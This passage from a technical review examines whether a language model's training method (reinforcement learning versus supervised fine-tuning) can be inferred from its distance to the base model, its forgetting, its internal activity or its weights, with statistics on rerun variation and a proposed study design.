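Weights are only an indirect guide to how a model works, since the size of a change to a weight may not match its effect. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore compared the internal activity of SFT and RL models that had reached similar accuracy on a new task. They gave each model random paragraphs from Wikipedia, recorded the list of numbers that represented each paragraph inside the model, and checked whether the paragraphs with similar lists were the same ones as in the starting model. A score of 1 means the pattern of similarities is unchanged. The RL model scored 0.94 and the SFT model 0.56.

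The gap is large and doesn't depend on the answer format, which can distort benchmark scores. But the scores have no measure of variation between runs. The comparison also omits SFT tuned to reduce forgetting, which might keep the starting model's internal patterns as well as its scores.

Their experiment with handwritten digits gives another reason to look at internal activity. Changes in activity predicted forgetting less well than KL did, partly because the curves relating these changes to forgetting differed between training methods. That difference helps identify the method, because two networks that have forgotten the same amount can still differ in their internal activity.

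*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* compared models by their circuits, which here are the sets of attention heads that carry out a task. Attention heads move information between positions in a text. To find a circuit, the researchers took two chemistry questions with different answers and replaced the activity of some heads on one question with their activity on the other. They searched for a small set of heads for which this replacement was enough to change the model's answer.

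The starting model's circuit contained 297 heads, about 52 per cent of all the model's heads. The SFT model's circuit had about 265 heads and included 52 per cent of the original circuit's heads, while the RL model's had about 296 and included 68 per cent. A random choice of 265 heads would include about 46 per cent of the original circuit, and a random choice of 296 about 51 per cent. SFT's overlap is therefore only 6 points above chance, and RL's is 17 points above.

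In the runs with the highest scores on the new task, SFT's overlap fell from 63.5 per cent after one pass through the data to 59.0 after two, while RL's rose from 69.8 to 72.5. At low scores, the two methods had about the same overlap. This suggests the gap depends on how far training has gone, much like the gap in forgetting.

Comparing circuits would correctly identify the RL model here, unlike comparing output KL. But *Mechanistic origins* trained its RL model on top of its SFT model, so the result doesn't show what a model trained only with RL would look like. Repeated circuit searches on the same model can also give different results. To interpret an overlap of 52 or 68 per cent, we would need to know how much two searches on the same model agree, and how much two runs of the same training recipe differ.

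### Using repeated runs as a yardstick

The most careful study of this problem is *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, by Chen, Le and colleagues (2026). They trained Qwen3-1.7B to call software functions, repeated each training recipe with different random seeds, and asked whether the finished models were farther from the starting model than from each other.

Their measurement uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes a model's internal activity as a small number of active features. In this case, 50 features out of 32,768 are active at a time. For 500 passages of general text, the researchers multiplied the activity of each feature in layer 14 by that of each feature in layer 22, averaged the products, and kept the 10,000 strongest links. This gave a graph of which features tend to be active together. The distance between two graphs is

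D = 1 − (links in both graphs) / (links in either graph).

SFT moved the graph by about D = 0.058. Two graphs with 10,000 links each are this far apart when they share 9,700 links, because they then have 10,300 distinct links between them and D = 1 − 9,700/10,300.

The range of distances between repeated runs is the rerun band. A run is outside the band if it is farther from the starting model than any two runs of its recipe are from each other. The table shows the results, including some runs that the researchers added later:

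| Recipe | Runs | Distance between runs | Distance from starting model | Runs outside the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, LoRA | 20 | 0.0298–0.0390 | 0.0571–0.0635 | 20 |
| SFT, all weights | 4 | 0.095–0.126 | 0.308–0.319 | 4 |
| DPO, 12 steps | 4 | 0.0298–0.0325 | 0.0317–0.0336 | 3 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 4 | 0.0303–0.0334 | 0.0317–0.0356 | 1 |
| DPO, 60 steps | 4 | 0.0294–0.0329 | 0.0317–0.0367 | 3 |
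| GRPO, all weights | 5 | 0.0354–0.0394 | 0.0338–0.0386 | 0 |

SFT's effect was much larger than the variation between runs. It also appeared in all four SFT runs on Llama-3.1-8B, with a different autoencoder, and in four other measurements of internal activity on Qwen. Replacing the trained autoencoder with random directions gave a similar result for SFT relative to the spread of the GRPO runs, so detecting SFT doesn't depend on the autoencoder's particular features.

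None of the GRPO runs left their band, even though GRPO learned more than SFT. On 100 test questions, GRPO raised accuracy from 53 per cent to about 89, while SFT raised it to only 64. Unequal learning is therefore unlikely to explain why GRPO changed the graph less.

In a separate measurement on single models, GRPO did shift the internal activity, by about 60 per cent as much as SFT, so the result doesn't mean that GRPO left the inside of the model unchanged. The band is also hard to fall outside, because every run starts from the same model. Suppose each run moves 3 units in a shared direction and 3 units in a direction of its own, with all these directions perpendicular. Each run then ends √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.24 units from the start. Any two runs are also about 4.24 units apart, because the shared movement cancels out and leaves only their separate movements. No run would be outside the band,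 even though half of every run's movement is the same. Chen, Le and colleagues accordingly describe the GRPO result as a failure to detect a change.

Rebuilding the graph of an identical model on a different type of GPU moved it by 0.030 to 0.037, about the distance between two training runs with different random seeds. The first version of the study mixed GPU types and found 0, 2 and 4 of the DPO runs outside the band after 12, 29 and 60 steps, which looked like an effect that grew with training. When all the graphs were built on one type of GPU, the counts became 3, 1 and 3, and the researchers withdrew that conclusion. Anyone comparing a finished model with its base would need to process both on the same hardware.

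### How much repeated runs can prove

The SFT runs look overwhelmingly different from the starting model. In the original set of four reruns, one SFT model's graph was 17.8 standard deviations beyond the average distance between runs. In a normal distribution, the chance of such a result would be practically zero, but four runs can't justify that conclusion. Chen, Le and colleagues prove that k runs can't give a p-value below 1/(k + 1), however large the distance is. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect.)

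In the proof, "no real effect" means that the starting model behaves like one more run of the recipe. There are then k + 1 models, and nothing distinguishes the starting model from the others. A model is the odd one out if it is farther from every other model than any of those others are from each other. At most one model can be the odd one out. If A and C both were, then for any third model G, A would be farther from G than C is, and C would be farther from G than A is, which is impossible. Since each of the k + 1 models is equally likely to be the odd one out, the chance that it is the starting model is at most 1/(k + 1).

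With four runs the limit is 1/5, or 0.2, well above the usual standard of 0.05. Reaching 0.05 takes 19 runs, so the researchers extended the SFT set to 20. All 20 were outside the band, which gives a limit of 1/21, or about 0.048. The six pairwise distances among four runs aren't independent observations, because each run appears in three of them.

The limit comes from using only the ranking of the distances. A stronger assumption, such as a normal distribution, could give a much smaller p-value from the same four runs, but four runs are too few to check that assumption. Even 1/(k + 1) depends on a simplification, because it treats the starting model as another run although all the runs began from it.

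Comparing two recipes directly takes fewer runs. At 29 steps, the original four SFT runs were between 0.0571 and 0.0615 from the starting model, and the four DPO runs were between 0.0317 and 0.0356. There are 70 ways to divide eight runs into two groups of four, and only two put the four largest distances in one group. If the recipes had the same effect, the chance of a separation this complete would be at most 2/70, or 1/35. This comparison is closer to what a test of training method needs, because we already know the model had some training and want to know which recipe produced it.

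Even so, a clear difference between two recipes doesn't show that the type of training caused it. The SFT and DPO runs had the same number of steps and the same kind of LoRA add-on, but SFT used ten times the learning rate and a larger dataset. GRPO differed from the main SFT recipe in more ways. It ran for 100 to 300 steps instead of 29, and it trained all the weights, while SFT trained only a LoRA add-on with 0.37 per cent as many parameters as the model. The five GRPO runs also varied in length, and one used a different reward, which widens their band and makes it easier for a run to fall inside it.

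The SFT runs that trained all the weights allow a somewhat fairer comparison with GRPO. They changed the graph by about 0.31, compared with less than 0.04 for GRPO, so the small size of the LoRA add-on can't explain why SFT looked different. If anything, the add-on's small size made SFT look more like RL. The remaining difference could come from the learning rate, the examples, or on-policy training, and these runs can't separate the three.

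The DPO results are a more serious problem for identifying RL. All 20 LoRA-trained SFT models were farther from the starting model than all five GRPO models, so a cut-off of 0.045 would separate those two groups perfectly. But the DPO models lay between 0.0317 and 0.0367, almost the same range as GRPO. The same cut-off would label all of them as RL, although they trained on 398 fixed pairs of right and wrong function calls, with no sampling during training. In this study, a small internal change is therefore a sign that a model did not go through this kind of SFT, but only weak evidence that it went through RL.

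Public models are harder to classify because they may have gone through several stages of training since the base model. Chen, Le and colleagues measured Tulu 3, an open family of 8B models that went through SFT, then DPO, then RL. SFT moved the graph by 0.33 and DPO by a further 0.20. Two separate RL runs from the DPO model added 0.04 and 0.09. There is only one model for each stage, so none of these steps has a rerun band. But someone who compared the final model with the base would mostly be measuring the effects of SFT and DPO, and could easily miss that the last stage was RL.

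## Using the gap to infer how one model was trained

A test of a single model needs two numbers. One is how often a result, such as a short distance from the base model, occurs after RL. The other is how often it occurs after any other training the model might have had. Their ratio, the likelihood ratio, multiplies the odds that the examiner would have given before running the test:

odds of RL after the result = odds before × P(result | RL) / P(result | not RL).

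Suppose a short distance from the base model is four times as common after RL as after supervised fine-tuning. If the two methods were equally likely before measuring, finding a short distance makes the odds 4 to 1 in favour of RL, which is an 80 per cent chance.

The second probability is harder to estimate because "not RL" covers many training histories:

P(result | not RL) = Σ w_k P(result | history k),

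where w_k is the share of non-RL candidates with history k. Most published comparisons fill this sum with one history, SFT on another model's answers. They can help decide between RL and that kind of SFT, which is a narrower question than whether a model had RL at all. Both probabilities should also come from models with the same starting model, the same new task and a similar gain, since distance depends on all three.

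Whether a model counts as RL-trained can be ambiguous. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), Qwen3-8B had no RL stage in its training but was distilled, both off-policy and on-policy, from a 235B teacher that had gone through RL. Reward therefore shaped Qwen3-8B's behaviour indirectly. The experiments on distance and forgetting concern only a model's own training after π0, so by that standard Qwen3-8B is not an RL model.

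### What the examiner needs

The examiner first needs the model that training actually started from. Without it, there is no distance to measure and there are no earlier scores to compare. Using the wrong starting model may be worse, because it gives a plausible number that measures something else. Qi and colleagues found that when RL followed SFT, the RL step changed the weights by only 0.004 to 0.17 times as much as the two stages combined. An examiner who measured from the model before SFT would therefore mostly be measuring the effect of SFT.

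Several methods can help find the starting model. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) returns a set of likely relatives with a controlled error rate. With two true relatives among 50 candidates, its sets had 96 per cent coverage and contained 2.1 models on average. *Witness Overlap* (2026) tries to identify the root of a model family and which models descend from which. Its first stage, which uses outputs to screen for related models, found 146 of 160 true pairs and wrongly flagged one of 2,400 unrelated pairs.

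Methods that identify a model's family work best with properties that later training barely changes, so those properties are poor evidence of the training method. *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) identifies a model's family from the distribution of strengths in its weight matrices. This distribution is nearly identical in Llama 3.1 and its descendant Tulu 3, despite the SFT, DPO and RL in between. *AttnDiff* (2026) compares attention patterns, and models trained with either PPO or DPO scored at least 0.9992 for similarity to the base model.

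The examiner also needs prompts from the new task, since a model can move far on those prompts and hardly at all on others. The examiner needs the same prompts to measure the gain and the starting model's success rate, which sets the minimum distance an accurate model must move.

If the examiner has only a list of possible training prompts, *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to narrow it down. The method samples several answers to each prompt and measures how many edits separate the most similar ones. Prompts from RL training produced more similar answers than unseen prompts did. Similar answers don't prove that a model had RL, because a model that had memorised its SFT answers might also repeat itself. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) also looks for training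 prompts, and it assumes the auditor already knows RL took place.

The last requirement is output probabilities, which anyone with the weights can compute. If a company provides only text, the examiner can still test for forgetting but can't estimate KL(π0‖π) by counting how often each answer appears. A 200-token answer with an average log-probability of −0.3 per token has a probability of e⁻⁶⁰, so it would practically never appear in a sample.

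### Trying a cut-off on published distances

The 18 distances that Chen and colleagues published show how a simple test would work. They cover two small models and three tasks, with one GRPO model and two SFT models in each of the six combinations. Suppose the examiner calls a model RL if its KL(π0‖π) is below a cut-off:

| Cut-off | RL models found, of 6 | SFT models called RL, of 12 | Total errors |
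|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 37 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 100 | 6 | 8 | 8 |

With these recipes, which included a distance penalty for GRPO, the GRPO model is the closest to the base in all six combinations. If the order within each combination were random, this would happen only once in 729 times, so the ordering is unlikely to be due to chance. But no single distance cut-off makes fewer than three errors.

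The main reason is that distances differ so much between tasks. Any cut-off between 2.6 and 25.0 sorts all six models correctly on IFEval, but on Countdown the cut-off must be between 70.6 and 796.7. An examiner who used an IFEval cut-off of 8 on Countdown would classify both RL models as SFT, and one who used a Countdown cut-off of 240 on IFEval would classify all four SFT models as RL.

A separate cut-off for each task would reduce the errors to one, and one for each combination of task and starting model would eliminate them. But these cut-offs are chosen to fit models whose training method is already known, so they would probably do worse on new models.

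An examiner who has only one model also lacks matched models to compare it with. On Countdown, a distance of 34.9 is very low and belongs to a GRPO model, but on IFEval it would fall between Qwen's two SFT models. To interpret the distance, the examiner would have to train comparison models from the same starting model on the same task, and guess what recipes the original developers might have used.

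### How the comparison group changes the answer

Suppose a test correctly flags 90 per cent of RL models, and that RL and non-RL histories are equally likely beforehand. The table shows the chance that a model had RL for two invented false-positive rates, meaning the share of non-RL models that the test also flags:

| | 20% false positives | 60% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Test flags the model as RL | 82% | 60% |
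| Test doesn't flag it | 11% | 20% |

The first figure is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), and the second is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6). If only one candidate in five had RL, the chance of RL would be 53 per cent given the first flag and 27 per cent given the second.

The same test could have both false-positive rates, depending on the mix of non-RL models. For example, it might flag 10 per cent of models trained with harsh SFT and 60 per cent of models trained with methods that resemble RL. Its overall false-positive rate would then be 20 per cent if four-fifths of the non-RL models had harsh SFT, and 60 per cent if none did.

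Published forgetting scores show a similar change. A cut-off of 2.3 points separates Chen and colleagues' small GRPO models from their small SFT models. In the reruns by Joshi and colleagues, the same cut-off correctly classifies all four GRPO settings and all four original SFT settings, but it misclassifies two of the four retuned SFT settings as GRPO. Tuning alone produced these false positives, though eight SFT settings are far too few to estimate an error rate.

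The following histories could defeat a test based on distance, forgetting or both:

- SFT with a low learning rate and enough updates can forget about as little as RL.
- SFT on answers from an RL-trained model can reproduce that model's behaviour, including its distance from the base.
- Self-distillation can keep a model close to its starting point without any score for correct answers.
- RL that runs for a long time, or on a task the starting model could hardly do, can move a model far enough to look like SFT.
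- RL after SFT leaves a model whose total distance mostly reflects the SFT.
- Replay of older material during SFT can prevent the forgetting that would otherwise give SFT away.

A short distance from the base model is stronger evidence against plain SFT on the answers of a very different model (a distant teacher) than it is for RL. Suppose half of all candidates had RL, a quarter had supervised training that resembles RL, and a quarter had plain SFT on a distant teacher's answers. If a test for short distance flags 90, 60 and 10 per cent of these groups respectively, a flagged model has a 72 per cent chance of having had RL and a 96 per cent chance of not having had plain SFT on a distant teacher's answers. The second probability was already higher before the test, at 75 per cent compared with 50, but its odds also rose more, by a factor of 8 compared with 2.6 for RL.

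The safer conclusion is therefore that the model was not trained by plain imitation of a distant teacher, but this holds only if such imitation leaves a model far from its base. Low forgetting can't support the conclusion, because retuned SFT also forgot little. A small distance from the base model might support it, but there is no data yet for the 10 per cent figure.

### What published classifiers can do

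No published classifier appears to identify whether a finished language model was trained with on-policy RL or SFT. Researchers have made similar inferences about much smaller networks. *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (2017) trained a model on the outputs of 5,000 handwritten-digit classifiers with known histories. From 100 queries to a new classifier, the model could predict which of three optimisers had been used 71.8 per cent of the time, against 33.3 per cent by chance. *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables* (2020) identified learning rules from statistics of weights and activations, including in network designs that its classifier hadn't seen. However, it used measurements taken during training, which someone with only the base and final models wouldn't have.

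For language models, the best template is a test that Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, designed for a different question: whether a model learned from a particular teacher's written reasoning. They fine-tuned 50 copies of Llama-3.2-3B on a Qwen model's reasoning and another 50 on reference answers. The copies, called shadow models, show what each history looks like. For each of 500 questions, Chen and Du measured how probable every shadow model found the teacher's reasoning, fitted a normal distribution to each group, and calculated

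λ = log [P(suspect's value | distilled) / P(suspect's value | independent)].

They then added up λ over all 500 questions. On a single question, a randomly chosen distilled model scored higher than a randomly chosen independent one only 67 per cent of the time. The total separated the two groups completely, because small differences in the same direction add up. An average λ of 0.05, for example, gives a total of 25.

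A model's values on different questions aren't independent, so that total can't be taken literally as a likelihood ratio. Chen and Du avoid the problem by ranking the suspect's total against those of the 50 independent shadow models. If it ranks above all of them, the p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02, the lowest possible with 50 shadow models.

An examiner could use the same procedure with RL and SFT models as the two groups. The main obstacle is that the test assumes the suspect was trained in the same way as the shadow models, but here the examiner doesn't know how the suspect was trained. Even a modest change in training mattered in Chen and Du's experiment, where models trained on paraphrased reasoning fell into the gap between the two groups, although the test still flagged them at the 5 per cent level. The existing test is better suited to the safer conclusion. If the examiner suspects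 a particular distant teacher, they can use the test to check directly whether the model imitated that teacher.

*Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) comes closest to classifying training methods. Paul trained 38 LoRA adapters for one 3B Llama model, including 10 with SFT and 14 with DPO on reversed preferences, which favoured the worse answers. A classifier using the singular values and directions of the weight changes separated SFT from DPO perfectly on held-out adapters.

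This doesn't show that the classifier detected the training method, because the SFT models learned from good answers and the DPO models from reversed preferences. The classifier also perfectly separated two groups of DPO models that differed only in which preferences Paul had reversed. The DPO add-ons shared one random seed and varied mainly in training length, and the test sets contained only two to five add-ons per class.

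The same classifier made no errors on familiar methods but failed on every add-on that Paul built without training, by writing a chosen change in the model's activity directly into the weights. It was meant to detect harmful changes, but it rated all of these add-ons as healthier than every DPO add-on.

Leverage, a measure defined in *What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026), looks more promising at first. It is the effect of a weight change on a model's outputs, measured by KL, divided by the effect of a random change of the same size. Among released models from several open families, leverage was 5.4 to 5.7 for SFT and 388 to 1,508 for RL, so any cut-off between those ranges would separate the two.

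But the SFT stages had also moved the weights at least 100 times as far as the RL stages, and leverage fell as SFT continued in Shiromani's controlled runs. At the same amount of weight change, the released RL models had only 1.2 to 4.5 times the leverage of a 7B model trained with SFT. Training with 16-bit weights and no 32-bit copy could lower leverage by a factor of up to seven, which is larger than the difference that remained between RL and SFT. Leverage for DPO ranged from 378 to 22,570, overlapping with RL.

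Two reruns of one released DPO recipe gave leverage values within 4 per cent of the original, while a plainer DPO recipe from the same starting model gave a value five to six times lower. Leverage may therefore be more useful for checking whether a model matches a claimed recipe than for identifying the general method.

### A study that could measure the error rates

To find out how well any of these tests works, researchers would need many models with known histories, in which the training method doesn't always come with the same data and settings. One possible design is:

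| What varies | Settings |
|---|---|
| Method and answers | SFT on a distant model's answers; SFT on answers saved from an RL run; SFT on the model's own answers, renewed at each pass; SDFT; 1–0 REINFORCE; GRPO |
| Learning rate | Low, medium, high |
| KL penalty towards the base | None, or the same penalty for every method |
| Random seed | Five |
| New task | Three, from easy to hard for the starting model |
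| Starting model | Three families |

The first two methods use the same algorithm but train on different answers. SFT on saved answers trains on answers similar to GRPO's, so comparing those two shows the effect of changing the algorithm. Adding the penalty to SFT as well as RL would show how much of the distance gap comes from the penalty.

The full design has 1,620 runs, which is feasible with small models. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) reports 0.23 GPU-hours for SFT on a 1.5B model and about 2.8 for a variant of GRPO. If the four methods that generate new answers each used as much compute as the GRPO variant, the whole study would take about 3,100 GPU-hours, plus testing time.

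The researchers should save each model at several points in training and compare versions with nearly equal gains on the new task. They should also match the length and format of the answers where possible, since a classifier could otherwise learn to recognise short answers instead of SFT. In some comparisons they could also match KL, which would remove distance as evidence and show whether forgetting or internal activity still helps identify the training method.

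Repeating each recipe with different random seeds would show how much the measurements vary between runs of the same recipe. If two recipes had the same effect, the chance that five runs of each fell into completely separate ranges would be at most 1 in 126, by Chen, Le and colleagues' formula.

Varying the seed doesn't show whether a test works on new training recipes. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) trained a classifier to identify which of three fine-tuned models had written a text. The models differed only in the order of their training data, yet the classifier was right about 40 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance. Because a classifier can learn traces of particular runs, researchers should set the cut-offs on some tasks and model families and test them on others.

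They should also hold out model sizes. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, SFT improved a 1.5B model by 23.2 points and DPO improved it by 17.9, but at 7B SFT gained only 0.6 points and DPO gained 8.0. Variation between seeds may also change with size. The standard deviation for DPO was 0.6 points at 1.5B and 2.0 at 3B, although the second figure comes from only two runs.

Researchers should report a separate error rate for each training history, because overall accuracy depends on how many models of each kind they trained. They should also report how high the true error rate could be even if the test made no errors. If a test labels none of 50 independent non-RL models as RL-trained, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent would take about 300 independent models, so 300 seeds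 of a single recipe wouldn't be enough.

Public models with documented training could provide a final check, but they are less useful for setting the cut-offs. For example, *WildTrace* (2026) uses the open Olmo 3 models, which were trained with SFT at a learning rate of 0.00008, then DPO, then 450 steps of GRPO at 0.000001. Across these stages, the learning rate, the data and the starting model change along with the method. Controlling for these differences may remove much of the method's apparent effect. Qi and colleagues describe one pair of SFT and RL runs, with controlled data and compute, whose weight changes were nearly identical in size and direction.

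### When two models behave identically

No test based on a model's outputs can distinguish RL from SFT in every case. If an SFT model and an RL model trained from the same base have identical output probabilities, they also match in distance from the base and in forgetting. Any such test would flag both models equally often, so its likelihood ratio would be 1 and the examiner's odds would not change.

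Nearly identical models are also hard to tell apart from samples. If their answer distributions for each prompt differ by at most ε in total variation, a test on n sampled answers can flag one model with a probability at most nε higher than the other. With ε = 0.0001 and 1,000 answers, the difference is at most 10 percentage points. Someone with exact probabilities could detect much smaller differences, but would still need a reason to think a particular difference came from RL.

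Weights might distinguish two models when their outputs can't. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) uses weights to test whether one model descends from another. Its score separated a model's fine-tuned descendants from models that had only learned to imitate it, and the score didn't change when Thakur and Khoury rewrote the weights in ways that left the outputs the same. But SFT and RL models trained from the same base are both its descendants, so this kind of evidence can't tell them apart.

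A model's internals can be used to infer its training method only if supervised learning and RL change them differently. *Distinguishing Learning Rules with Brain Machine Interfaces* (2022) tested this in small simulated networks. For each network, the researchers calculated how each method should change its hidden activity, then compared both predictions with the actual change between early and late training. The comparison identified the right method when the supervised rule sent its errors back through connections sufficiently different from the network's true output connections. When the two sets of connections are similar, the two predictions are much the same.

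In the extreme case, even a model's internals can't reveal whether it was trained with RL or SFT. Suppose a developer trains a model with 1–0 REINFORCE and saves the correct answers it trained on, in order. A second developer starts from the same model and runs SFT on the saved answers, with the same batches, optimiser and step sizes. Every update is the same, so the two models end up with identical weights, and only the training records could show which model came from RL.
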